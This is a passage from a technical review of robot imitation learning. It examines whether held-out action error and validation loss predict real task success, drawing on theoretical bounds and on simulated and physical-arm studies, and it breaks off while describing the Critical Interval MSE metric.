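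DAgger's guarantee also depends on how well a single policy in the chosen class can fit the expert's actions across all the collected states. Recovering from mistakes may be harder to learn than avoiding them, in which case $\varepsilon_\pi$ will be larger than the held-out error on the original demonstrations. As a proxy, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is more informative than $\varepsilon$, but it requires rollouts and an expert to label them, so it saves little effort compared with counting successes.

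Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, ask when a developer can do without the expert's extra labels. They distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations:

- **Easy.** The network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough data then drives $\varepsilon$ to zero, and there are no errors to compound.
- **Hard.** The network can't represent the expert's policy, and the expert never visits some of the states that the learner reaches. Growth of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is then unavoidable without further access to the expert.
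- **"Goldilocks".** The network can't represent the expert's policy, but the demonstrations include every state the learner reaches, at least occasionally. If the learner visits no state more than $\kappa$ times as often as the expert does, then $\varepsilon_\pi \le \kappa\varepsilon$, and the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of $\kappa u T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

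Spencer and colleagues found that the simulated benchmarks then common in imitation-learning research all belong to the easy regime, and that plain behaviour cloning solves them. If so, finding that held-out error tracks success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that it does so on a real arm. A real arm's camera may not show everything the operator knew, and no operator demonstrates every way of fumbling a ball.

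### Log loss and the length of the task

The quadratic bound starts from the proportion of wrong frames. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead uses the proportion of whole runs that contain any mistake, $\varepsilon_{\text{run}}$. This proportion is the same whether the runs are the expert's or the policy's, because the two coincide until the first disagreement. The calculation therefore does not have to account for the change of states that makes errors compound, and the gap in expected reward is at most $R\,\varepsilon_{\text{run}}$, where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn (1 for a pass-or-fail task).

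The value of $\varepsilon_{\text{run}}$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $T\varepsilon$. It equals $\varepsilon$ for the policy that gets one demonstration in a hundred entirely wrong, which is why that policy does so well. For discrete actions, the proportion of held-out demonstrations that a policy reproduces without a mistake is therefore a safer proxy than its accuracy per frame.

Foster and colleagues then show how training can keep $\varepsilon_{\text{run}}$ small. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy assigns to the expert's action, summed here over every step of every demonstration. (Language models train on the same loss.) If a developer minimises it on $n$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

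$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward, so higher is better, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among. The horizon $T$ doesn't appear. On this result, a task that is ten times longer needs no more demonstrations, provided that the total reward stays the same and the policies to choose among are no more numerous.

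This requires that the expert's own policy be among the candidates and that the size of the candidate set not grow with $T$, which in practice means using the same weights at every step. If the expert is random, the error may shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the expert's policy is not among the candidates, the horizon can again multiply the remaining error.

In their experiments, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the horizon for a simulated two-legged walker or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex network. The theorem also concerns the policy that training finds by minimising log loss. It does not guarantee that, of two imperfect policies, the one with the lower loss will complete more tasks.

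### Continuous actions

Robot actions are usually continuous, so it isn't useful to classify each one as simply right or wrong. A policy that is off by a thousandth of a degree on every frame has a 0–1 error rate of 100%, so neither the quadratic bound nor its pass-or-fail version guarantees anything. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that even in a simple one-dimensional problem with noiseless data, a learner can make its average distance from the expert arbitrarily small and still, in the worst case, almost never match the expert exactly.

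Distance is the natural replacement, but a small distance can grow exponentially. One of their illustrations uses a single number $x$ that the policy must keep near zero:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + a_t.$$

Suppose, for example, that a position error $x$ becomes either $1.05x + a$ or $-1.05x + a$ at each step, where $a$ is the policy's action. The sign is fixed but unknown to the learner. The expert knows it and keeps $x$ at zero, so the demonstrations contain no evidence of how to respond when $x$ is anything else. If the learned policy responds with $a = kx$, the error is multiplied at each step by $1.05 + k$ if the sign is plus, or by $-1.05 + k$ if it is minus. No value of $k$ makes both factors smaller than 1.05 in size. If the developer hedges with $k = 0$, an initial error of one micrometre grows to more than two metres after 300 steps. If the developer instead guesses the sign and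 gets it wrong, the error grows even faster.

That system is unstable without control, so some error growth is unsurprising. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers systems in which disturbances die away both without control and under the expert's control. They construct pairs of such systems whose demonstrations look identical, but in which the response that suits one system destabilises the other. A learner that imitates the expert closely on the demonstrations must destabilise one of them. For any policy that varies smoothly with the current state, uses no memory, and is either deterministic or adds the same random noise in every state, the rollout error is at least of order $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. If the system can be unstable without control, the growth can reach $2^T$ for any policy.

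When Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary behaviour cloning on one of these constructed systems, the rollout cost rose during training while the validation loss fell, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was one of the worst. Random noise outperformed every learned policy because the system settles when nothing pushes it consistently in one direction. These systems are deliberately awkward and don't establish how often real arms behave this way, but they rule out any general theorem that low distance error is enough for good performance when the system is stable and the expert is smooth.

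Policies outside the "simple" class, including Diffusion Policy and policies that execute chunks of actions, did better in the same experiments. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces compounding errors, and that a "delayed" policy gets exactly the same reduction as a chunked one. It suggests that fewer decisions may not be necessary for this benefit, although *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) recounts a common explanation that chunking helps because it leaves fewer decisions in which to go wrong.

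Another response is to round continuous actions to a finite set, so that exact matches become possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach, including the rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can itself compound exponentially.

A robot's motor controller also affects how errors spread. It converts a target position into a force, and its gains determine how hard it pushes towards the target. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) shows how fixed gains amplify or damp a policy's prediction errors during a rollout. The same policy, with the same held-out error, could therefore succeed at different rates on two arms that differ only in their gains.

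### Checkpoints that differ only slightly

Because errors compound, validation loss can be a poor guide to choosing a checkpoint. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained imitators of a simulated two-legged walker under nearly ideal conditions, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic simulator, and an expert that the imitator's network could represent. Validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts swung sharply throughout training, even between consecutive weight updates.

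Block and colleagues took a checkpoint with a good reward, shifted its weights by small amounts in two directions, and tested each new policy in 20 rollouts. Reward varied erratically, while validation loss changed almost linearly. The swings in reward persisted even with fresh demonstrations at every training step, so a shortage of data was not the cause. They attribute the swings to random noise in each training update. The noise is harmless in a single prediction, but its effect grows as the walker's movements change what it observes next.

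They offer a simple model of a "cliff". Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\mu$ the ideal weights. The loss, $\frac{1}{2}\|\theta - \mu\|^2$, changes gradually with $\theta$. The reward stays close to its maximum while $\theta$ is within a small radius of $\mu$, then drops abruptly outside it. A walker close to overbalancing behaves like this, because a tiny difference in foot placement decides whether it falls. If $\theta$ keeps crossing the boundary during training, it will produce good and bad checkpoints with nearly the same loss.

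The finding is compatible with the horizon-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues, who used a version of the same walker. Their theorem describes the policy that actually minimises log loss, while the noisy updates that Block and colleagues studied keep a network moving around near a minimum. The best remedy Block and colleagues found was to keep a running average of the weights during training and run the averaged network. This reduced the swings in every set-up they tried and never lowered performance. For a developer with ten saved checkpoints and no time to test them, averaging is probably more useful than comparing small differences in validation loss.

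### Several right answers

Action error can also be high for a policy that works well when a situation allows more than one good action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from errors in fitting the data and from covariate shift.

In the earlier example, demonstrators pass a red ball on either side. Suppose the ball lies directly between the gripper and the basket, and the gripper hits the ball if it passes within 5 cm of the ball's centre. The operator passes 10 cm to the left in half the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the other half. When the operator chooses a side, the camera image doesn't show which one it will be. Three policies compare as follows on held-out demonstrations.

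| Policy | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Avoids the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two paths | 10 cm | 100 cm² | never |
| Always passes on the left | 10 cm | 200 cm² | always |
| Picks a side at random | 10 cm | 200 cm² | always |

Absolute error doesn't distinguish the policy that always hits the ball from the two that never do. Squared error gives the best score to one of the two that never hit it, and if squared error is also the training loss, no policy can have a lower validation loss than that one.

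Averaging over a whole demonstration makes the problem even harder to see. Once the operator has started to go round one side, the recorded images show which side it is, and all three policies can continue correctly. If the ambiguous part lasts 10 of 300 frames, each policy's overall mean absolute error is only 0.33 cm. Scoring only the ambiguous frames would raise all three errors equally, so the policies would still tie.

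Log loss is only partly better here. A policy that assigns half its probability to each side has the lowest possible log loss and always avoids the ball. A policy that always goes left succeeds just as often, but its log loss is infinite because it assigns no probability to the right-hand path. Small differences in timing can also increase the error without causing failure. If the operator pauses before closing the gripper, a policy that skips the pause will have a large action error on those frames but may just finish sooner.

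In Foster and colleagues' bound for random experts, the slower $1/\sqrt{n}$ part is proportional to the square root of a variance that measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected reward. If passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, this variance is zero. Such harmless variety therefore reduces the reward of a policy trained on log loss very little, as long as the network can represent both options, but it still raises the action error of any policy that settles on one of them.

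### When low action error guarantees success

The results above give several sets of conditions under which low held-out error guarantees a success rate close to the demonstrator's. High error does not imply a low success rate, because the policy may do the task in a different way that also works.

If actions are discrete and the expert is deterministic, the policy's success rate is at most $T\varepsilon$ below the expert's, where $T$ is the number of frames in a run and $\varepsilon$ is the per-frame error rate. It is also at most $\varepsilon_{\text{run}}$ below, where $\varepsilon_{\text{run}}$ is the fraction of recorded runs on which the policy makes at least one error. A developer can estimate both bounds from held-out recordings alone, but the per-frame bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/T$.

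If the demonstrations include the states the policy reaches, and the expert could recover from a wrong action in any of them, the shortfall is at most $\kappa u T\varepsilon$. With $\kappa = 2$, $u = 0.05$, $T = 300$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 3 percentage points, compared with 30 for $T\varepsilon$ alone. Estimating $\kappa$ requires rollouts on the robot or in a good simulator.

**Varied demonstrations.** For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread out smoothly instead of lying along a few thin paths. The expert must also be able to steer the system back after a disturbance, the expert and learned policies must both be smooth, and the action error must already be below a threshold. An operator could produce such data by adding small disturbances and correcting them.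 *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this kind of data collection as a way to avoid the exponential lower bounds.

**Stability under the policy's own control.** Suppose that, with the learned policy in charge, a disturbance of size $\delta$ to one action moves the state $j$ steps later by at most $B\lambda^{j}\delta$, where $\lambda < 1$. One can then treat the expert's run as the policy's run with a disturbance at every step, equal to the difference between the two actions. If that difference never exceeds $\delta$ on the demonstrated states, the policy's path stays within

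$$B\delta\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) \;=\; \frac{B\delta}{1 - \lambda}$$

of the expert's, however long the task lasts. With $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a policy whose targets are never more than 1 mm off will keep the gripper within 1 cm of the demonstrated path. If the task tolerates a deviation of 1 cm, the policy succeeds whenever the expert would have.

This calculation depends on the largest error on any frame. An average error of 1 mm over 300 frames could come from a single frame that is off by 30 cm. The calculation also depends on the system being stable when the learned policy is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed systems which show that stability under the expert's control doesn't guarantee this. Developers who don't already know how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action can't confirm stability under the learned policy from the demonstrations,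 so they need rollouts to test it.

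## Action error and validation loss tested on robot arms

Practitioners have long disagreed about whether to trust validation loss. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can select policies that almost never succeed. The developers of ACT later chose checkpoints this way, according to Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024).

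### Choosing a checkpoint in simulation

Mandlekar and colleagues, whose study is usually called robomimic after its software, worked mostly in simulation, where they could run every saved checkpoint for 50 rollouts to find the best one. They tested rules for choosing a checkpoint on two tasks. In one, an arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. In the other, two arms pass a hammer between them and put it in a bin. For each task, they used 200 demonstrations by experienced operators to train a plain network and a recurrent one, which retains information from earlier observations. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

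| Task | Input | Network | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | object positions | plain | 20.0% | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Nut | object positions | recurrent | 7.3% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Nut | images | plain | 20.6% | 44.7% | 62.0% |
| Nut | images | recurrent | 35.3% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | object positions | plain | 0.0% | 11.3% | 17.3% |
| Hammer | object positions | recurrent | 4.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
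| Hammer | images | plain | 16.0% | 38.7% | 55.3% |
| Hammer | images | recurrent | 0.0% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

Relative to the best checkpoint, choosing by validation loss lost between 57% and 100% of the success rate. Ignoring the validation data and keeping the last checkpoint lost between 12% and 35%. (The paper's own summary, a decrease of 10% to 100%, covers both rules. The often-quoted "50 to 100% worse" comes from a post by the Stanford AI Lab and refers to validation loss alone. Cowling's summary places these losses on a robot, but they come from the simulated tasks.)

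Noise inflates these gaps. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of about 80%, the highest measured rate would be about 12 points too high on average. Noise could therefore explain much of the gap between the last checkpoint and the best one, but it can't explain the 77 points that the recurrent network lost on the nut task when Mandlekar and colleagues chose its checkpoint by validation loss.

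Holding out 30% of the demonstrations for validation instead of 10% didn't help either. The lowest-loss policy succeeded 2.7% of the time on the nut task, against 80.7% for the best policy, and 0.7% against 64.0% on the hammer task. Selecting by lowest loss picked policies from too early in training, because validation loss usually reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300 (an epoch here is a fixed number of training updates), while the best success rates came much later. In many runs, loss and success rose together, probably partly because the recurrent networks output a probability distribution over actions. As that distribution narrows, loss rises sharply on held-out frames where the recorded action differs from the prediction, even if the prediction is getting better.

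Hugging Face ran a smaller simulated test with its open-source LeRobot library. One task was PushT, in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Diffusion Policy, trained on 206 demonstrations, succeeded 40% of the time after 20,000 training steps and 63% after 50,000, while its validation loss more than doubled. By 90,000 steps, the loss had fallen most of the way back and success had dropped to 51%. Of these three checkpoints, the one with the lowest loss had the lowest success rate. The squared error of the output actions also tracked success poorly. It rose by about 3% between 40,000 and 60,000 steps, while success rose from 61% to 63%, and was still about 3% above its 40,000-step value at a late checkpoint with only 50% success.

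The other task was handing over a cube, with ACT trained on 50 demonstrations. Between 30,000 and 100,000 steps, ACT's success rate rose from 53% to 62% while its validation loss fell by 2%. Each success rate comes from 500 episodes, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point rise. But Hugging Face picked the checkpoints for these larger evaluations after a noisier first round had suggested a mismatch. The results can show that success sometimes changes without a matching change in loss, but three checkpoints per comparison are too few to estimate how often this happens.

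### Four kinds of policy on a real arm

Cowling's study of October 2026 made the comparison on a physical robot, using the ball-and-basket task. Cowling held out 25 of the 225 demonstrations and arranged the other 200 into nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200. Cowling trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ on every set, with up to four random seeds, and also trained Diffusion Policy on a trimmed copy of the demonstrations. Cowling then compared offline scores with 930 rollouts of 82 checkpoints. Most checkpoints had ten rollouts, over the same ten ball layouts.

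More demonstrations raised the success rate of every kind of policy. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. As the number of demonstrations rose from 12 to 200, held-out action error fell by between 31% and 40%. Within each kind of policy, lower error therefore went with higher success.

Cowling tested whether action error helps predict success once the number of demonstrations is known. Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving every checkpoint the average success rate for its dataset size, so by design action error contained no further information about success. Cowling also calculated the correlation between action error and success rate among policies trained on the same demonstrations, by subtracting the average for each dataset size from both.

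| Policy | Checkpoints | ρ between error and success | ρ expected from dataset size alone (95% range) | ρ within a dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | -0.88 | -0.89 (-0.95 to -0.82) | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 15 | -0.55 | -0.50 (-0.80 to -0.13) | -0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | -0.68 | -0.62 (-0.78 to -0.42) | -0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | -0.48 | -0.48 (-0.76 to -0.16) | +0.11 |
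| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | -0.23 | -0.34 (-0.70 to +0.29) | -0.16 |

All five observed correlations fall within the range that dataset size alone would produce, and none of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Action error provided almost the same information as dataset size, since its correlation with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations was between -0.95 and -0.99.

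The error probably falls because held-out demonstrations increasingly resemble ones the policy has already seen as training positions fill the table more densely. Cowling recovered the ball positions from the camera images and found that the green ball in a typical held-out demonstration lay 19 mm from the nearest one in the training set with 12 demonstrations, and 5 mm away with 200.

The lack of correlation across ACT's seeds is weak evidence against action error, because the seeds' robot results differed by no more than chance would produce in ten rollouts each. There may have been no real differences to predict. SmolVLA is a better test because its seeds differed by more than chance. With 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts for the four seeds, but their action errors differed by only about 1%.

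Action error was a worse guide to success when comparing different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success across the table's five rows was +0.90, so the policies with lower errors tended to succeed less often. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

Part of this reversal comes from chunk length. The score covers 100 predicted steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy, and later steps are harder to predict. Scoring every policy over the same 24 steps, which Cowling lists as future work, would remove the problem. The comparison also covers only five policies, so two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.90 or more in 5 of the 120 possible orderings.

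SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ both execute 50 steps at a time, so their errors are directly comparable. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had an error of 4.98 and a success rate of 38%, while $\pi_{0.5}$ had an error of 5.11 and a success rate of 73%. Cowling treats this as evidence that the reversal holds in a fair comparison. The errors are so close that it seems better to call them tied, in which case action error didn't reflect the 35-point difference in success but didn't clearly rank the policies in the wrong order.

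All of these results come from one task, one arm and one laboratory. Cowling also kept the number of training steps fixed for each kind of policy, so training on 12 demonstrations repeated each frame roughly 17 times as often as training on 200. The results therefore compare particular training recipes and don't establish which architecture is best.

### The arm that never starts

The difference between SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ came almost entirely from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest position, which Cowling calls initiation failure. This was the most common failure in the study, occurring in 96% of rollouts for untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% for SmolVLA, 9% for trimmed Diffusion Policy, and 0% for ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$.

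Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the operator always moved eventually. They may even reward it. Before the operator's first movement, each recording contains an idle stretch, typically 2.8 seconds long, and these stretches make up 17.4% of all frames. On most of those frames the recorded action is to stay still, so a policy that never moves would score almost perfectly on them. In a rollout the same policy keeps seeing an arm at rest and keeps it there. (Driving researchers know a similar failure as the inertia problem.)

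Chunk length may be one reason some policies were more prone to it. A typical idle stretch lasts about 84 frames. ACT's chunks are 100 steps long, so even one predicted from the first idle frame should include some movement. A 24-step chunk from Diffusion Policy includes movement only if it starts in the last 24 idle frames. But chunk length can't fully explain the difference, since $\pi_{0.5}$ executes the same 50 steps as SmolVLA and always started.

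Cowling tested the role of the idle frames by cutting them from the start of every demonstration and retraining Diffusion Policy. In four matched pairs of models, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts (5%) to 34 in 70 (49%). The trimmed models' validation scores looked slightly worse, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Cowling scored each group on its own version of the held-out demonstrations. If a policy makes no error on the idle frames, removing them raises its average error by 21% without changing its behaviour. Still, nobody would have predicted a large improvement on the robot from the offline scores.

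Lighting also contributed. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux but ran the main tests in ordinary room light, at 117 to 394 lux. In a separate test in brighter light, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. The difference was small for SmolVLA, which started in 36 rollouts against 32. Held-out recordings made in the original lighting can't be used to test how a policy responds to a darker room.

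The benefit of averaging the weights during training, which Block and colleagues recommended for their unstable walker, was less certain. Cowling compared 11 pairs of models trained with and without it. Action errors within each pair differed by at most 1.5%, and for most pairs averaging made little difference on the robot. But the two untrimmed Diffusion Policy models with averaging started in 12 of 20 rollouts, against 2 of 20 for the two without, a difference that the offline scores did not reflect. Cowling trained the members of each pair separately and tested them on different days, so the improvement may have come from ordinary variation between training runs.

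Action error looked much more useful in the rollouts where the arm moved. For SmolVLA, action error had a rank correlation of -0.81 with success in those rollouts, but only -0.18 with how often the arm started moving. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ had nearly equal errors and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts where the arm moved. Cowling concludes that action error predicts success well once the arm starts moving.

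That conclusion may be too strong because the -0.81 correlation covers all five dataset sizes, so more demonstrations could again be lowering the error and raising the success rate separately. ACT is a useful comparison because its arm always started. Its error correlated with success at -0.88 overall, but dataset size alone accounted for this, and no correlation remained among policies trained on the same demonstrations. The SmolVLA result shows that initiation failure was hiding a relationship between error and success, but not that action error can pick the better of two SmolVLA policies trained on the same data.

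*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a study of robot hands, also separates an early stage of a task from what follows. It compares 67 offline metrics with success on a real robot. Among rollouts in which the robot had picked up the object, the best validation loss had a correlation of only +0.08 with the rate of successful insertion (p = 0.72). If the p-value comes from a standard test, those figures imply a little over 20 checkpoints, too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. Still, excluding early failures doesn't make every offline metric informative about later ones.

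### Why loss can rise while actions improve

Cowling found that validation loss behaved quite differently from action error for both Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. At every dataset size, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose to between two and about five times that value. Meanwhile, action error stayed roughly level with small datasets and fell with large ones. With 200 demonstrations, it fell by 29% for untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 18% for trimmed Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

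For both diffusion and flow matching, the loss measures how well the network removes noise from an action, averaged over many noise levels. The action error is computed only on the final action, after all the denoising steps.

Cowling's explanation is that a network trained for a long time on a fixed set of demonstrations learns to pull any noisy input strongly towards an action from that set. The correct action in a held-out demonstration isn't exactly one of those, so at many noise levels the network pulls the input strongly towards the wrong action. The final action can still improve, because the network is getting better at selecting a training action that nearly fits.

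An invented example with one joint shows how this works. Suppose the recorded action on a held-out frame is $a = 11°$. Training adds noise $\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the strength and $\varepsilon$ is a random number with variance 1. If the network responds to any noisy input by restoring it to a fixed angle $\hat a$, its estimate of the noise is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{(a + \sigma\varepsilon) - \hat a}{\sigma}, \qquad\text{so its squared loss is}\qquad (\hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon)^2 = \left(\frac{a - \hat a}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

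The same one-degree miss therefore costs a hundred times more when the noise is ten times weaker.

Suppose an early checkpoint restores strongly corrupted actions to 8° and leaves weakly corrupted ones unchanged. Its average loss on the weakly corrupted actions is 1, because leaving them unchanged means estimating zero noise. A late checkpoint has memorised a training action of 10° and restores every input to that angle. With strong noise of 5° and weak noise of 0.5°, the two checkpoints score as follows.

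| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at strong noise | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Loss at weak noise | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Average loss | 0.68 | 2.02 |
| Final action | 8° | 10° |
| Action error | 3° | 1° |

The loss triples while the action error falls by two thirds. Real networks are more complicated, and Cowling offers memorisation as an explanation without isolating it experimentally. Computing the held-out loss separately at each noise level would test this directly, because if memorisation is the cause, most of the increase should come from the weaker noise.

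Whatever the explanation, a developer who stopped when validation loss began to rise would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run after a tenth of its planned training. At that point, Cowling's policies had action errors as much as 41% above their final values. ACT trains directly on the error in its actions, so its two scores moved together, falling slowly by a few percent and then levelling off.

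Training loss ranks dataset sizes backwards. When Cowling scored the policies on the 12 demonstrations they had all trained on, the models trained on only those 12 had the lowest loss and the worst success rates. Their loss was low because a model with only 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly. Higher loss correlated with higher success, at +0.86 for ACT, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for $\pi_{0.5}$.

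### A thousand simulated chess moves

With only ten rollouts per policy, success rates can vary a lot by chance. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, ran 1,000 simulated trials for each model, which gives success rates accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Their task uses a simulated version of the arm in Cowling's study. The arm has to move a chess king between two squares, identified to the policy only by name, such as e4 and a5, and then return to rest. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on nested sets of 100 to 10,000 demonstrations and held out another 30 for validation. The demonstrations came from a scripted expert, which varied its speed and made small mistakes that it then corrected, to resemble a human operator.

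Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not work. With 100 demonstrations, the loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates and then more than doubled, while the success rate rose from zero to 10%. No model succeeded before about 4,000 updates, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss never completed the task.

Action error fell steadily during training but differed little between the models. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. In Cowling's study, action error at least tracked the amount of data. The king's base is only 20 mm wide, and a grasp that is a few millimetres off knocks the piece over, so an average error of 22 mm must come from much more than imprecise grasping. Timing probably contributes, because the expert's speed varies between demonstrations and even a very good policy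 will often be ahead of or behind the recording.

Kripner and Straka also measured how accurately the policies identified their current stage of the move. This accuracy neared its final value after about 4,000 updates, long before success began to climb. The policies learned to touch the king first, then to grip and lift it, and were still improving at placing it when training ended.

The other major finding concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Kripner and Straka kept it constant for most of training. From several points along the run, they then started a separate "cool-down", lowering the rate to zero over the last 10% of the updates. With 10,000 demonstrations and 165,000 updates in total, success changed as follows:

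- 29% just before the cool-down began;
- 49% after the remaining updates at a constant rate;
- 60% after the same number of updates with a cool-down;
- 57% when they averaged the weights over those updates instead.

At a constant learning rate, success rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next while action error declined smoothly. Block and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated walker and attributed it to noise in individual training updates. The chess results fit that explanation, since cooling down the learning rate and averaging both reduce the noise. A developer who compares checkpoints without doing either may be comparing temporary fluctuations. Early stopping on the constant-rate checkpoints would have given a policy 18 points worse than the same run could produce with a cool-down.

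Kripner and Straka measured the 22 to 24 mm action errors on the constant-rate checkpoints, but the 8% to 48% success rates on the cooled-down models. A cool-down can double the success rate, so it may also change the action error. Measuring both on the same weights would show whether action error separates the finished models better. The study also covers a single task, with one training run per setting. They tested ten policies on a real arm, with 25 trials each, but compared offline scores with success only in the simulator.

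### Where the scores are still useful

Cowling recommends using held-out action error to decide when to stop training. ACT's error came within 2% of its final value after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 untrimmed demonstrations was the only policy clearly still improving when training ended, as its error fell by 4.6% and 5.7% over the second half. A developer would have good reason to train it for longer, but would have decided against it based on validation loss.

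A flat error curve is a weaker reason to stop training. Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so the study doesn't show whether success levelled off along with the error. The success rate of Hugging Face's ACT policies rose nine points after their validation loss had nearly stopped changing. Longer training can also hurt, as success on PushT fell late in training. When a policy's action error has levelled off, it's worth running at least a few rollouts of a later checkpoint before discarding that checkpoint.

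Cowling also recommends using offline scores to detect broken training runs, incorrect lists of demonstrations and faulty training recipes. Comparing many similar runs should reveal these mistakes, because a model trained on the wrong files will usually have a much higher error than the others. Differences this large are easy to see in a score averaged over thousands of frames.

The evidence that held-out error can catch faulty training recipes is weaker. In the earlier scaling study, Cowling fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ by low-rank adaptation, which trains small matrices added to the model, in this case adjusting less than 0.1% of its weights. These policies succeeded in only 4 of 110 rollouts, compared with 130 of 200 when Cowling trained the whole action head. The pilot run showed no obvious sign of the problem. Its training loss was flat from about step 4,000 to step 12,000, and Cowling used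 that plateau to set the length of training. The later comparison of offline scores with rollouts leaves these models out, so it doesn't test whether held-out error would have exposed the project's most obvious recipe failure.

Cowling proposes a separate offline test for initiation failure. A developer would give the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, while the arm is still at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within the first second. The recordings and checkpoints needed to try this already exist, and so do the rollouts needed to check whether the test predicts how often the arm starts.

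## Action error restricted to the moments that matter

Averaging action error over a whole demonstration weights every step equally, whether or not the task depends on it. Suppose a task takes 300 steps and only 10 of them decide the outcome, such as when the gripper closes on the ball. Mistakes on the other 290 do no harm. Policy A errs on 10% of those 290 steps and on none of the decisive ones, while policy B errs on half of the decisive steps and on none of the others.

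| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps, on average | 29 of 300 | 5 of 300 |
| Error rate over all steps | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| Error rate over decisive steps | 0% | 50% |
| Success rate | 100% | 0.1% |

The last row assumes that every decisive step must be right and that B has an independent 50% chance at each, so its chance of getting all ten right is $0.5^{10}$. B has a much lower average error, but A has a lower error on the decisive steps.

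The decisive steps can be marked fairly loosely. If the marked steps include the 10 decisive ones and $m$ harmless ones, A makes $0.1m$ mistakes on them and B makes 5, so A scores better as long as $m$ is below 50. But if the marking misses all the decisive steps, the ranking is as wrong as before.

### How Critical Interval MSE works

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a metric called Critical Interval mean squared error (CI-MSE). They compare it with "raw MSE", which averages the same kind of error over whole demonstrations. Calculating CI-MSE takes four steps.

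1. **Marking the intervals.** A vision-language model watches each held-out demonstration and returns the start and end times of its critical intervals. An interval typically begins when the gripper is about 5 cm from an object it will grasp, or about 10 cm from the place where it will put something down, and ends when the grasp or placement is complete. Risky handling, such as moving a fragile object through a narrow gap, also counts. Long free movements, idle time and the return to rest don't.
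2. **Matching the run-time smoothing.** A policy that predicts chunks at successive steps makes several predictions for the same moment, and many robots execute a weighted average of them, a method called temporal ensembling. CI-MSE scores this average, over up to $H$ predictions, because it is what the motors would receive.
3. **Allowing for small timing differences.** Dynamic time warping pairs each predicted action with a recorded action close to it in time, choosing the pairing with the smallest total error. With a window of $W = 1$, a prediction can match the recorded action one step earlier or later at no cost.
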